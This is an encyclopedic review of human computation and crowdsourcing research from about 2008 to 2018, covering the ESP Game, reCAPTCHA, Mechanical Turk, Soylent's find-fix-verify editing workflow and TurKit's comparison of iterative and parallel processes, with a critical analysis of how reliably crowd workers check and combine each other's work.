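# Crowdsourcing workflows and microtask decomposition in human computation research

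## Human computation, Mechanical Turk and the microtask

Human computation uses people to carry out steps of a process that a program controls. The program sends a person a small piece of work, such as a photograph to label or two sentences to compare, waits for the answer, and uses it like the result of any other calculation. From about 2008 to 2018, researchers in human-computer interaction tried to extend this to work much more complex than labelling. They wrote programs that split editing, article writing, planning, research and even software development into short tasks, paid strangers on the internet to do them, and combined the answers. Their experiments are also relevant to factored cognition, the broader idea that people can do hard thinking through many small, mostly independent steps, each with little context.

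People organized and divided mental work long before the web. Little (2011), in *Programming with Human Computation*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, gives the example of the Mathematical Tables Project, which the US Works Progress Administration started in 1938 and which employed groups of human computers for ten years. The web and small electronic payments made such work fast and very cheap. Little wrote that anyone could pay 100 people around the world a cent each to name their favourite colour and expect the answers within a day.

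### Labels from a game, words from a security check

The modern use of the term "human computation" goes back to Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who first got people to do such work without paying them. His ESP Game, which went online in August 2003, paired two strangers at random and showed both the same image. They could not communicate or see what the other typed. Their only instruction was to type the same word as their partner, for as many images as possible in two and a half minutes. In an example from *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004), one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other types "handbag" and then "purse". Because both typed "purse", the program stores it as a label for the image.

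Players weren't asked to describe the image, but it was all they had in common, so typing a word about it gave them the best chance of a match. Because the two players couldn't confer, a match was decent evidence that the word fit. The next time the image came up, the program banned the words that earlier pairs had agreed on, which pushed players from general words like "man" toward more specific ones. In four months the game produced 1,271,451 labels. Fifteen outside raters looked at the first six labels on each of 20 images and judged about 85% of the words useful for describing the picture to someone who couldn't see it.

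Von Ahn's next system, reCAPTCHA, used the effort people were already spending on CAPTCHAs, the strings of distorted characters that website visitors must type to prove they are not programs. It replaced the random characters with two words from scanned books and newspapers. One was a control word, whose spelling the system had stored. The other was a word that text-recognition software had probably misread, because two programs disagreed about it or their reading was not in an English dictionary. If a visitor typed the control word correctly, the visitor's reading of the unknown word counted as one vote. Each program's guess counted as half a vote, and a reading needed 2.5 votes to win, so two people and one program in agreement were enough. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues report in *reCAPTCHA* (2008) that visitors deciphered over 440 million words in the first year.

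On 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, reCAPTCHA got 99.1% of words right, compared with 83.5% for standard recognition software. This matches the accuracy guaranteed by professional services in which two people type the same text and someone reconciles the differences. Von Ahn and colleagues note that this can seem counterintuitive, because professionals read each word in its sentence while website visitors saw it alone. Combining several people's answers with the software's guesses made up for the missing context. It must also have helped that a printed word has one correct reading and that the picture usually contains everything needed to identify it. Most of the remaining errors came from an earlier stage, where the software had divided the page into words incorrectly or missed some words altogether.

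### A market where a program can hire people

It is hard to use fun or login screens to get people to do other jobs. Little notes that many problems do not turn naturally into a game, and that even a well-made game needs people who want to play it. Mechanical Turk, the online market that Amazon opened in late 2005, used money instead. Little calls the result a "human procedure call". The programmer writes a line of code that calls on a person as it would a function, and gets an answer minutes or hours later.

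On Mechanical Turk, a requester (the person or program that posts and pays for the work) posted a short task, usually a web form with instructions and a price. Amazon called these "human intelligence tasks", or HITs. Workers chose tasks from a list, and the first qualified worker to accept a task got it, without bidding or an interview. The requester saw only the worker's anonymous ID. Afterwards the requester decided whether to pay, and workers could not appeal a rejection. These rules gave requesters nearly all the power, but Little also credits them with cutting overhead enough to make a one-cent task worth posting.

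Microtasks are short and self-contained, so a worker can finish one in seconds or minutes without knowing the whole job. In February 2010 a team at Carnegie Mellon collected the descriptions of 13,449 groups of tasks on Mechanical Turk and found that the most common price was $0.03. Typical work included identifying objects in a photo, removing duplicate records, transcribing audio and looking up details in a data set. Many tasks took less than a minute.

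Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, and gave requesters until October 30 to approve or reject the last submissions, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). On the Amazon Mechanical Turk homepage, the company gave no reason beyond a regular assessment of its services. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who was among those who relied on the site as a full-time job, reports that more than 500,000 workers had once signed up. Some insurance and travel firms were still using the site and had to look for a replacement, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* (2026).

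The older experiments would have been hard to repeat even before Mechanical Turk's closure. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of the workers were using AI to do the tasks. An experiment on what people can do with microtasks is hard to interpret if nearly half of them may be using AI. The work from 2008 to 2018 is difficult to replace because it mostly predates that problem.

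### Split, do, check, join

Most tasks on Mechanical Turk stood alone, but a few businesses chained tasks together. One early example is CastingWords, a transcription service whose software split each recording into overlapping segments. A worker transcribed one segment, other workers checked the text against the audio, and the software joined the checked pieces into a complete transcript.

A plan like this is called a workflow. It sets which tasks go out, in what order, and how the output of one feeds the next. Splitting the work is called decomposition, and joining the results is called merging. The check is needed because strangers working for pennies make mistakes, misread instructions or sometimes cheat. For simple questions, a requester can get much of the same protection through redundancy, by giving several workers the same task and comparing their answers.

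Transcription is unusually easy to split into microtasks. CastingWords paid people to listen and type, and none of them had to plan the transcript because a recording already has an order. Joining the segments takes no judgement either, since they follow that order, and the overlap between them presumably helps to line up the edges. A checker can also judge each segment on its own.

Independent labelling is even easier, which largely explains why it dominated the early years. A requester can turn a thousand photographs into a thousand tasks without further planning. Workers don't need to see each other's answers, and the requester can combine five answers to the same question by majority vote without reading them. A worker who does badly spoils only a few labels, which matters in a market where requesters know almost nothing about workers' skills and workers can leave at any time. Labels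 were also immediately useful, for example as training data for machine-learning researchers.

Writing a short article about a city involves deciding what to cover and in what order, finding the facts, writing the text and editing it until it reads as one piece. Most of these steps depend on the others. If one worker writes about getting around and another about neighbourhoods, without seeing each other's work, both may explain the subway, or one may recommend a district that the other tells visitors to avoid. The article can then repeat and contradict itself even if each section is fine when read alone. Planning a holiday has the same problem, and the choice of hotel on Monday also changes what makes sense on Tuesday.

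Majority voting does little about this. Two workers may well label a photo with the same word, but they will almost never write identical paragraphs. Workers can vote for the better of two paragraphs, but they can't judge whether it fits a page they haven't seen. Large groups of strangers write together on Wikipedia, where a small core of leaders does much of the work and organizes the rest. A worker on a three-cent task has no reason to take on that role and usually can't contact the other workers.

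Lost context can spoil even a clerical job. Little built a workflow to transcribe handwritten medical forms that showed each worker only one field, cropped from the form. This was meant to protect privacy, on the reasoning that a stranger who reads "HIV" without a name attached learns nothing about anyone. But some people had written "same" in a zip code field, referring to another zip code on the page. A worker who saw only the crop could transcribe the word correctly and still leave the requester without a zip code. Redundancy guards against careless workers, but it would not have helped here because every worker would have seen the same crop.

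Little takes seriously the possibility that this is generally true. Society may already have found about the right size of task to give one person, and most knowledge work may be too interconnected to divide further. Little also gives reasons for optimism. Different readers notice different mistakes, so many people looking briefly may catch more of them than one person looking for a long time. The average of many independent guesses is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses. Factories gained enormously from dividing labour, and offices might too. Dividing a job into a hundred pieces also limits the harm any one worker can do, whereas a lone expert having a bad day can ruin a whole project.

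The arguments about many readers and averaged guesses are persuasive for finding errors and choosing between options, but they offer little guidance on how to compose something whose parts must agree. The factory comparison has the same gap. An assembly line works because an engineer has already designed the product and specified how its parts fit together, and in writing or planning, that design is a large share of the job.

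### Careers or piecework

By 2013, researchers had built enough experimental systems to argue about where the field was heading. The best-known statement is *The Future of Crowd Work*, a survey by Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues organized around the question of whether crowd work could become a job they would want for their own children. They hoped it would become complex and collaborative, with programs coordinating novices, experts and algorithms on work then done by ordinary firms. They compared the market to a distributed computer in which each person is a processor. They also drew on the study of organizations, since companies have long had to divide work, assign it and combine the results.

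Kittur and colleagues called most crowd work of the time a dead-end job and feared that the market would settle into assembly-line piecework. They cite reports that Mechanical Turk paid about $2 an hour on average, with no benefits. At the common price of three cents a task, a worker would have to finish 67 tasks an hour to earn that, or about one every 54 seconds, including the time spent finding each task. They also saw a return of Taylorism, the early twentieth-century practice of breaking factory jobs into simple motions that managers time and prescribe. Smaller tasks let requesters replace skilled workers with unskilled ones, and people who do only small tasks learn little from them.

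Kittur and colleagues paid 104 experienced Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India $2 each to comment on these themes. The sample was small and informal. One worker complained of monotony and saw no long-term payoff. Another liked the site because it had no hierarchy and "anyone can be their own boss", whereas the proposal included promoting workers into management. Many blamed requesters for bad results, and Kittur and colleagues largely agreed. They had seen many cases where requesters blamed laziness for poor work that was caused by unclear instructions or a broken form. Requesters who have worked on a project for months easily forget how little of it a stranger can see.

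The hope and the fear both depend on decomposition, which makes them harder to separate than the paper's framing suggests. Cutting an article into three-cent tasks would let a crowd write it, but it also leaves each worker with a task too small to learn from. More context would help with both problems, but it takes time to read, and requesters pay for time. Kittur and colleagues discuss this trade-off mainly in terms of efficiency, confidentiality and whether workers know what they are agreeing to do. The zip code example suggests that it affects the quality of the work at least as much.

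They described crowd workflows as "still quite brittle" and most successful on narrowly targeted tasks. Several existing systems, and others built in the following years, tried to go further, starting with something as modest as shortening a paragraph. Their designers made different choices about who plans the work, who checks it and how much each person sees, so comparing their results can help show which kinds of work can be done well when split among people who each see only a fragment.

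## Soylent and find-fix-verify editing

Soylent was an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent parts of a document to Mechanical Turk and brought the workers' edits back into the text. Bernstein, Little and colleagues presented it in *Soylent* (2010) and named it after a food made of people in a 1973 film. Its three commands were Shortn, which trimmed wordy passages; Crowdproof, which checked spelling, grammar and style; and the Human Macro, which passed on any request the writer typed, such as changing a story to the present tense.

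Editing is easier to split into microtasks than writing an article from scratch, because the author has already decided what to say and in what order, and many of the faults in a draft are confined to a sentence or two. Even so, the Soylent team found that they couldn't give a paragraph to a crowd worker and use the result unchanged.

### Lazy Turkers and Eager Beavers

While building Soylent, the team dealt with 8,809 workers across 2,256 tasks. Their rule of thumb was that about 30% of the answers to open-ended tasks were poor. Open-ended tasks have many acceptable answers, so a program can't check a response against a stored answer the way reCAPTCHA checked its control word.

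Bernstein and colleagues described two kinds of "Turker" (slang for a Mechanical Turk worker) who gave bad answers. The Lazy Turker does as little as possible to get paid. One test paragraph, from a high-school essay on *Of Mice and Men*, was full of mistakes, including the phrase "for a theme to be pervasive is must be present". A worker asked to proofread it only inserted one letter to correct the spelling of "comradeship". *Crowd-Powered Systems*, Bernstein's 2012 MIT doctoral thesis, adds that this was the only word in the paragraph that a web browser would have underlined.

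An Eager Beaver is a worker who does too much. Another worker, asked to reword a phrase in the same paragraph, replaced "dominant" with ten synonyms in a row, from "principal" to "critical", which made the sentence ungrammatical. Other Eager Beavers left comments in the document or reformatted it.

Bernstein and colleagues think both types of worker want to show the requester clearly that they have done the job, which makes sense when the requester can refuse to pay. But some workers also made harmful mistakes in good faith. They shortened the novel's title to *Of Mice*, or changed the text to call it a movie. Such mistakes are worse than laziness if the next worker builds on them.

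### Finding, fixing and verifying

The team's answer was a workflow called find-fix-verify, which gives three separate groups of workers three narrow jobs. Shortn shows how it works.

The program splits the text into paragraphs and shows each paragraph to ten Find workers, who each mark at least one phrase or sentence that could be shorter. It treats any area where their marks overlap as a "patch" and keeps the patch if at least 20% of the workers, or two of the ten, agree on it.

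This threshold has to be low. Pavlick, Yan and Callison-Burch (2014), in *Crowdsourcing for Grammatical Error Correction*, point out that for any given error, most workers will probably make no correction, so a simple majority would approve few edits or none. If each worker independently had a one in five chance of noticing a particular fault, two or more out of ten would mark it 62% of the time, while a majority would do so less than 1% of the time.

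Each patch goes to three to five Fix workers. They see the whole paragraph with the patch highlighted, but can edit only the sentences that contain it. In Shortn they also vote on whether the patch could be cut entirely, and if so the program adds deletion to the options.

Three to five new Verify workers then see the different rewrites in random order, with the changes marked. The program bars anyone who wrote a fix for that paragraph, so nobody can vote for their own work. In Crowdproof, the workers vote for the best rewrite because the program needs a default correction. Shortn needs as many usable options as possible, so its workers flag rewrites that contain serious language errors or change the meaning, and the program removes those flagged by a majority.

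The writer then chooses a maximum length with a slider. For each patch, the program picks either the original wording or one of the surviving rewrites, making the paragraph as long as possible without going over the limit. This is a form of the knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about packing items into limited space, and a computer can solve it quickly. The program considers only length and treats any rewrite of one patch as compatible with any rewrite of another.

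Although it would be cheaper to have the same person find and fix a problem, Bernstein and colleagues separated the two tasks because a Lazy Turker who can choose will always choose the easiest error and leave the hard ones. When the program assigns the patch, even a lazy worker has to do something about it. The separation also makes it possible to merge workers' edits, because five rewrites of one patch are direct alternatives. If five people each rewrote the whole paragraph, the program couldn't identify which changes were attempts to fix the same problem.

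Verify is a separate stage so that people who had no part in writing a suggestion can look at it critically. The thesis describes this as a "productive tension" between workers. The team also believed that workers are better at judging suggestions than at producing them, which is a much bigger claim.

### The price of a paragraph

In the Shortn trials, the team paid $0.08 for each Find task, $0.05 for each Fix and $0.04 for each Verify. Ten Find workers cost $0.80. If they agree on two patches, with five Fix workers and five Verify workers for each, the Fix tasks cost $0.50 in total and the Verify tasks $0.40, so the whole paragraph costs $1.70.

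The actual cost averaged $1.41, also with about two patches per paragraph. Nearly all of the saving came from the Find stage, which cost $0.55, enough to pay about seven people instead of ten. The program could move on after 20 minutes if six people had answered, and evidently it often did. Two people still had to agree on a patch, so the smaller groups had fewer chances of a match.

The paper reports that Shortn used between 158 and 362 workers per text, but these counts don't fit the reported costs. Even at $0.04 each, 158 workers would have cost $6.32, while the paper gives a total of $4.57 for that text. The spending implies about 26 paid answers per paragraph, roughly half what the worker counts imply. Shortn shortened the blog post's paragraphs by roughly 15 words each.

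Soylent's median wait for workers, summed over the three stages, was 18.5 minutes, compared with 118 seconds of work. These medians don't reflect the tasks that stalled, and whole paragraphs took from 44 minutes to more than eight hours. Bernstein later showed that this was mostly a problem with the market. In his thesis experiments, workers agreed to stay on call for about half a cent a minute, and when the longest possible wait was under ten minutes, about half of them responded within two seconds of an alert.

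### Shorter texts, corrected texts and typed requests

The team tried Shortn on five texts: a blog post, a published research paper, a draft of another, a rambling email from the Enron archive and some dense technical writing. One pass reduced them to between 78% (the email) and 90% (the draft paper) of their original length. Workers were best at cutting plainly unnecessary words, for instance shortening "are going to have to offer" to "have to offer".

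The team fed the blog post back in, and after three rounds it was less than half its original length. They judged that it had lost little readability or major content. This seems slightly generous, since the version printed in the thesis runs two sentences together, leaving a stray capital in "on his own and The only way people".

To test Crowdproof, the team counted 49 errors by hand in five other texts. The workers caught 33 of them (67%) and fixed 29 (59%), while Word's own checker found 15. The workers and the checker tended to find different errors, and together they flagged 40 (82%). That 82% is the share flagged, although the paper's conclusion describes it as found and corrected. The team counted an error as caught if it fell inside a patch, whether or not anyone had noticed that particular error.

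Crowdproof's results varied a lot between texts. It caught all nine errors in one text that Word's checker had passed, and fixed eight of them. In a text by a student writing in a second language, it caught only five of 12. It also found "introduce" where the Soylent paper needed "introducing", a mistake that Word, eight authors and six reviewers had missed.

The Human Macro did not use find-fix-verify, so it gives some idea of how workers handle a request when nobody checks the result. Five computer science students, five administrative staff and one of the researchers wrote instructions for five kinds of task, and the team sent each request to five workers. On average, 88% of the answers showed that the worker had understood the request and made an honest attempt, but only 70.8% were free of mistakes.

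The gap was widest when the job was to put a passage into the present tense. Every worker understood what to do, but only 20% to 60% of the results were flawless, depending on who had written the request. Some workers changed every verb except one. Bernstein and colleagues considered these nearly perfect answers dangerous, since a user might also miss the one small mistake. On jobs with two requirements, such as finding a picture and proof that its licence allowed reuse, some workers found only the picture.

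### Are people better at checking than writing?

If workers check better than they write, a requester can get good work from unreliable people, in word processing and elsewhere, by collecting several attempts and paying others to pick out the good ones. Factored cognition needs similar checking, because a long chain of small steps will fail unless somebody catches most of the bad steps.

Bernstein and colleagues based the claim mainly on Crowdproof. Fix workers suggested 62 different corrections, 28 of which (45%) were ungrammatical, yet after the vote Crowdproof had fixed 29 of the 33 errors it caught. The team inferred from this that workers are "much better at verification than they are at authoring".

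The voters clearly helped, since picking suggestions at random would have given a bad one 45% of the time. But their job was easy, because they only had to recognize a sound suggestion. If 55% of suggestions are sound, the chance that at least one of three is sound is about 91%, assuming they are independent. The 45% figure also counts each distinct suggestion once. If three people write the same good correction and two write different bad ones, two of the three distinct suggestions are bad, although most of the writers got it right. In that case, the program could have picked the most common answer without paying anyone to vote. Bernstein and colleagues don't report how well that would have worked, so it is hard to say how much the voters improved the result.

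Shortn is a harder test because its Verify workers had to reject every bad rewrite rather than choose one good one. The team checked whether each of the 126 suggested rewrites was grammatical.

| Suggested rewrites | Kept by Verify | Removed by Verify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 74 | 15 | 89 |
| Ungrammatical | 18 | 19 | 37 |
| Total | 92 | 34 | 126 |

In the Verify stage, workers caught about half of the ungrammatical rewrites but also rejected 15 grammatical ones. Of the 92 rewrites they kept, 18 were ungrammatical, so the share of ungrammatical rewrites fell from 29% to 20%. The checkers made 33 wrong decisions out of 126, or 26%, which makes them about as unreliable on this measure as the workers who wrote the rewrites. (The paper prints 137 as the divisor, apparently by mistake, but this barely changes the result.) Approving every rewrite would have produced 37 wrong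 decisions.

This is probably a little unfair to them, because they were also supposed to remove rewrites that changed the meaning, and some of the 15 grammatical rewrites may have done that. The sample also had only 37 bad rewrites, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

The wording of the task probably also weakened the checking. It told each worker to tick at least one rewrite with significant language errors and at least one that changed the meaning. If five workers followed those instructions with two good rewrites, at least one rewrite would get three or more ticks, and the majority vote would remove it. If four bad rewrites came up together, a Lazy Turker could tick only the worst and move on.

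The other evidence for the claim is anecdotal. Bernstein describes asking a crowd to rewrite news headlines in the style of Dr. Seuss. Only a few attempts were good, but the crowd could tell which ones. As in Crowdproof, workers picked the best of several candidates, and anyone can judge whether a headline is funny by reading it.

Checking a text is much harder when the evidence is outside it. In *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (2018), researchers asked 50 Mechanical Turk workers to check the numerical claims in a newspaper article against a spreadsheet of the data. The workers found none of the wrong claims. Workers found 42% when they had only a single paragraph to check. With a program for checking such claims, workers found 56% in the article and 86% in the paragraph. Smaller pieces made checking easier, which is encouraging for decomposition, but good tools mattered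 just as much.

Checking can also cost too much. *Crowdsourcing County-Level Data on Early COVID-19 Policy Interventions in the United States* (2021) used Mechanical Turk workers to verify the dates of local policies. Reducing the error meaningfully took five verifiers per county at $18.40 each, or $92 per county, so the researchers combined the original answers instead. Guiding verifiers through a checklist of common mistakes made little difference compared with simply asking whether the date appeared in the sources.

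I would therefore accept only a narrower version of the claim.

People who see several attempts side by side can often pick a good one, at least when everything they need is on the screen. They are much less reliable at catching every bad answer, and long chains of reasoning depend on catching them all. If each step left errors in 20% of what it passed on, as Shortn did, and any error spoiled the steps after it, a five-step chain would be free of errors only about a third of the time.

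### Faults that no single worker could see

Some of the remaining errors came from how find-fix-verify divides the work. All four errors that Crowdproof caught but failed to fix shared a patch with another error. The Fix workers corrected the more noticeable one and left the other. Separating Find from Fix stops a Lazy Turker from choosing the easiest error in the paragraph, but the worker can still choose the easiest one in the patch.

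Workers also lacked background knowledge. In the student's text, they didn't know that "GUI" stands for "graphical user interface", so they couldn't tell that the author meant the plural, "GUIs". In a research paper, they removed "In this paper we argue that", which looks like padding to an outsider but tells academic readers where the main claim is. Adding more workers from the same crowd wouldn't help much if hardly any of them know the term or the convention.

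The most revealing failure came from two reasonable edits to a sentence in the technical text, which described two groups of bits, each followed by its name in brackets. One worker cut one group's description but kept its name, and another cut the other group's name but kept its description. Either cut could have worked alone, but together they left a mismatched pair. Both workers could see the whole paragraph but not what the other was deciding, and the Verify workers judged rewrites of each patch separately, so the user was the first person to read the combined result. Pavlick and colleagues similarly point out that Soylent's user still does the final quality control by hand, which makes the system harder to scale.

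Soylent mostly could not handle larger edits. In a commentary on the system, Kittur (2015) notes that quality can suffer when a change covers a large area or several related places. For example, renaming a character from Michael to Michelle means changing "he" to "she" throughout, and Bernstein and colleagues listed this as a future feature. Shortn left the removal of whole arguments or sections to the author. Bernstein acknowledges in the thesis that workers may collectively read every word of a document without any of them knowing enough to recommend such a cut.

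The restrictions that contain bad workers also hold back good ones. A professional editor who took a Fix task might see that the paragraph needed reordering, but could only change the sentences around one patch, and less skilled workers could then vote the edit down. This matters because workers vary greatly in skill. When Pavlick and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers correct sentences by learners of English, the crowd as a whole did worse than the best automatic systems of 2013, but many individuals did the task reliably. Bernstein suggests letting workers send a difficult passage for special handling, which would give skilled people a way around the fixed steps.

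Soylent's workers could tell roughly what the author meant from a finished draft. Systems that produce new text give workers less guidance. In *How We Write with Crowds*, Feldman and McInnis (2020) reviewed 24 crowd-writing systems and interviewed 18 of the researchers behind them. One researcher had tried asking workers to expand notes into full sentences, but dropped the feature after a note against drilling in Alaska came back as an argument strongly in favour of it.

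## TurKit and the comparison of iterative with parallel work

Soylent's Fix workers each rewrote a passage without seeing the other rewrites, and other workers then voted out the bad ones. A program could instead show each worker the previous worker's version and ask for an improvement, roughly as Wikipedia articles are written. A worker who starts from a draft can spend the time improving it but may keep its mistakes. In 2010 Little and colleagues at MIT and the University of Washington compared the two methods, using a tool they had written to run Mechanical Turk tasks in sequence.

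### Paying once for each answer

*TurKit*, by Little, Chilton and colleagues, describes a tool that lets programmers use Little's "human procedure calls" in ordinary JavaScript. To improve a paragraph, a script has one worker write a better version, has others vote between it and the old one, keeps the winner and repeats.

A one-cent task took four minutes on average to come back, and a script with hundreds of tasks could run for days. If the computer restarted or the programmer found a bug halfway through, an ordinary program would lose the answers it held in memory, and the requester would have to pay for them again.

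TurKit avoids this with a method called crash-and-rerun. It saves every answer in a database. When the script reaches a question that nobody has answered yet, it stops, and TurKit starts it again from the top a little later. On each new run, TurKit immediately returns the answers it has saved, so the script gets back to where it stopped without paying workers twice. Repeating the computer's own work takes very little time. TurKit could replay the group's largest script, which posted 956 tasks, in 10.6 seconds.

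A TurKit script has to follow the same path every time it runs, because TurKit matches answers to questions by their order. If the script picks two items at random for a vote, it must save that choice, or a later run could attach the answer to a different pair. In Little's example, a script collects five ideas and then sorts them. If the programmer changes five to ten after the sorting has begun, TurKit will treat the first sorting answer as a sixth idea.

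In return, a programmer can run the first half of a script and look at the answers before writing the second half. Other researchers can replay a finished experiment from its saved answers without hiring anyone. Over about a year, the group ran 20 scripts and bought 29,731 answers for $364.85, or about 1.2 cents each.

### Two ways to arrange the same tasks

Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, build their workflows from two kinds of task. A creation task asks for new content, such as a paragraph or a name, which the program has no way to evaluate. A decision task asks for a vote, rating or comparison of existing content, and the program can use the answer to choose what happens next. They arranged these tasks in two patterns:

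```
Iterative:  write → improve → vote → improve → vote → ...
Parallel:   write, write, write, ... → vote → vote → ...
```

In the iterative pattern, each worker sees the best version so far. In the parallel pattern, the same number of workers start from scratch, and voters pick the best result afterwards. Both patterns use the same number of paid tasks, so the main difference is whether workers see earlier work. The team tried both patterns on three kinds of work and barred workers from taking part in both for the same item.

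### Longer descriptions of pictures

In the first experiment, workers wrote factual descriptions of 30 photographs, using at most 500 characters for each. Each process used six writers, paid 2 cents each, and five rounds of voting, with five votes per round at 1 cent each. A finished description cost 37 cents, including 25 cents for voting. Other workers then rated the descriptions from 1 to 10.

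The iterative descriptions received an average rating of 7.9 and the parallel ones 7.4, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The iterative descriptions were also longer, averaging 336 characters compared with 241. In the team's data, each extra character went with a rating about 0.005 points higher, so the 95 extra characters would predict 0.48 points of the 0.5-point gap. After accounting for length, the team found no significant difference between the processes.

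The longer descriptions were still an improvement, because they contained more facts, which the instructions asked for. Workers in both processes spent about the same time, typically 150 seconds, but those in the iterative process could spend it adding to someone else's text. They mainly added to the end in 31% of cases, reworked or expanded the existing text in 27%, and ignored it and started again in only 17%. A requester might get much of the same benefit by asking independent workers to write more, an instruction the experiment didn't include.

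Voting also affected the results. For a photograph of lightning, the iterative process ended with a description rated 8.7 and the parallel process with one rated 7.2. But one of the parallel writers had written a description rated 8.3, which voters rejected by three votes to two. That decision accounted for most of the gap for this picture. The iterative voters made a similar but smaller mistake when they replaced a version rated 8.6 with one rated 8.4. Successive drafts of one text will often be closer in quality than separate texts by different people, so iteration may also make poor voting less harmful.

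### Company names and the best of the bunch

In the second experiment, workers named six invented companies. Six workers in each process, iterative and parallel, suggested five names each for every company. Those in the iterative process saw all the names suggested so far. The team didn't use votes to narrow the list, and other workers rated every name.

The iterative names averaged 6.4 and the parallel names 6.2. The gap grew as the lists got longer, and names from the sixth and last round averaged 6.7. The significance test (p = 0.02) overstates the certainty of that figure, because it treated the names as independent although each worker had written five of them. A few poor contributors pulled the fourth round below the parallel average.

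A company needs only one name, however, so the best suggestion matters more than the average. The names printed in Little's thesis give these top ratings:

| Invented company | Best iterative name | Best parallel name |
|---|---|---|
| Live cooking help | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Headphones | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Computer books | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| Custom lamps | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Anonymous support chat | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Calorie tracking | 8.1 | 8.1 |

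The parallel process won four times, lost once and tied once. Little and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the ratings, which had a variance of 0.68 for the iterative names and 0.90 for the parallel ones. A process with a lower average can still produce more of the best results if its results vary more.

A name rated 9 is 2.6 points, or 3.15 standard deviations, above the iterative average. It is 2.8 points above the parallel average, but this is only 2.95 standard deviations because the parallel ratings vary more. If the ratings are normally distributed, the chance of reaching 9 is about 1 in 1,240 for an iterative name and 1 in 630 for a parallel one. The team calculated that the two normal curves cross at a rating of 8.04, above which the parallel curve is higher.

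The reasoning is sound, but it explains only a small part of this result. With 30 names per company, these curves predict that the best name will score about 8.1 in either process, with the parallel process ahead by only about 0.05 points. The actual gap between the best names averaged 0.27. The parallel process won four of the five untied contests, but this is weak evidence that it is better, since it would do at least this well 19% of the time if the two processes were equally good.

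Normal curves are also a questionable choice here because they have no upper limit, while a name's rating can't exceed 10. Scores have less room to vary as their average approaches that maximum, so some of the narrower spread could come from the scale rather than from workers copying each other. Little and colleagues suggest a beta distribution, which has fixed endpoints, as a possible improvement.

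Average ratings were a little above 6 out of 10, but the highest rating for any of the 346 names was 8.3, so the practical ceiling may have been much lower than 10. Only four names scored above 8.04, where the parallel process is supposed to have the advantage, and each process produced two of them. Because the curve was fitted mostly to mediocre names, it is a poor guide to how often people think of excellent ones.

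The wording of the names is better evidence that workers influenced each other. For the support chat company, the first worker in the iterative process used the word "chat" in all five names, and so did the next two workers. The first three parallel workers used it in only three of their 15 names.

Other researchers have found the same trade-off with tasks that are easier to score. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, groups competed in a data science contest, and the experimenters varied how efficiently solutions could spread among members. In every trial, the best solution from groups with less efficient networks was better than the best from groups with more efficient ones. Slower sharing presumably gave people more time to try different approaches before they all copied the leader.

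### A wrong reading that made sense

For the third experiment, the team wrote 12 short passages and blurred them until some words were illegible on their own. Sixteen workers per process, paid 5 cents each, typed as many words as they could into boxes under the image. In the iterative process, the boxes already contained the latest guesses. The team expected this to help, just as a crossword is easier when someone else has started it. For each word, the program took the most common of the 16 guesses.

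The iterative process got 65% of the words right and the parallel process 62%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.73). The small lead may come from how the program counted guesses. An iterative worker who left a word alone was in effect voting for it, while parallel workers could agree only if they arrived at the same word separately. If the program had picked the right word whenever anyone suggested it, the parallel process would have led by 76% to 71%, though that difference isn't significant either.

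One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house" and warned that everything was old and expensive. Early workers in the iterative process misread it as an offer of help that began "Please do ask" and promised to bring the reader anything. By the eighth worker most of the boxes were full. The next eight workers changed little, and the process finished with 30% of the words correct. Several people working alone deciphered the whole passage almost perfectly, so the image was readable enough.

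The wrong guesses supported each other. If a worker suspected that "ask" should be "not touch", the correction would clash with the rest of the text, and the worker would have to doubt most of the other guesses as well. One worker on a different passage complained, "It's distracting with the words filled in". The 2010 paper also reported that iterative workers spent less time on the task, which might suggest that they weren't trying as hard. Little withdrew that finding in the thesis, where a test better suited to the skewed times showed no significant difference.

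On a passage about killer whales, the results were reversed. The iterative process got every word right except one, while the merged parallel answers began "There Have are beautiful dont". Probably too few people working alone could read enough of the passage for their guesses to agree, whereas in the iterative process each correct word made the next one easier to guess. Showing people earlier work can help when that work is good. *CrowdMOT* (2020) found that workers tracked objects in videos more accurately after seeing high-quality annotations by previous workers.

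The passage about the house is a warning for factored cognition, because a long chain of small steps can go wrong even when the people in it could do the whole job correctly. Adding more workers won't necessarily fix this, since sixteen people who have all seen the same mistaken draft don't give independent opinions. People who haven't seen the earlier answers have to do some of the checking.

### Working apart before working together

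Little and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a hybrid in which several iterative chains run separately and later workers continue only the best one. This would reduce the risk that one bad start ruins the result, but each chain would have fewer workers. Sixteen workers divided among four chains would give each chain only four rounds, whereas accuracy in the experiment kept rising for about eight.

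Someone would also have to recognize the best chain. For the passage about the house, a voter who didn't study the image might well prefer a fluent but wrong offer of help to a correct reading with gaps. Separate chains would at least differ, which would show that something needed checking.

Liem, Zhang and Chen (2011) used disagreement in this way in *An Iterative Dual Pathway Structure for Speech-to-Text Transcription*. They split recordings into ten-second clips and assigned people to one of two chains for each clip. Each person could edit recent transcripts from their own chain, but earned points for matching transcripts from the other chain, which they couldn't see. Copying a mistake was therefore a poor strategy unless the other chain contained it too. The program accepted a clip when the last two transcripts from each chain all matched.

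Among 147 Harvard undergraduates, the paired chains got 96.6% of the words right, compared with 93.6% for people working alone. The two groups transcribed different clips in different weeks, and the people working alone received random scores, so they had no reward for accuracy. Liem and colleagues also suspected that the solo clips were easier, which would have put the paired chains at a disadvantage. They didn't test one chain on its own, so it isn't clear how much the second chain helped.

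In *Crowdlines*, Luther, Hahn and colleagues (2015) ran a test closer to ordinary knowledge work, asking workers to combine eight psychology syllabuses into one outline. In the linear version, each new worker merged another syllabus into the growing outline. In the tournament version, four workers merged pairs of syllabuses, two merged the results and one produced the final outline. Both versions used seven workers and cost $14 before fees, and the team ran each ten times.

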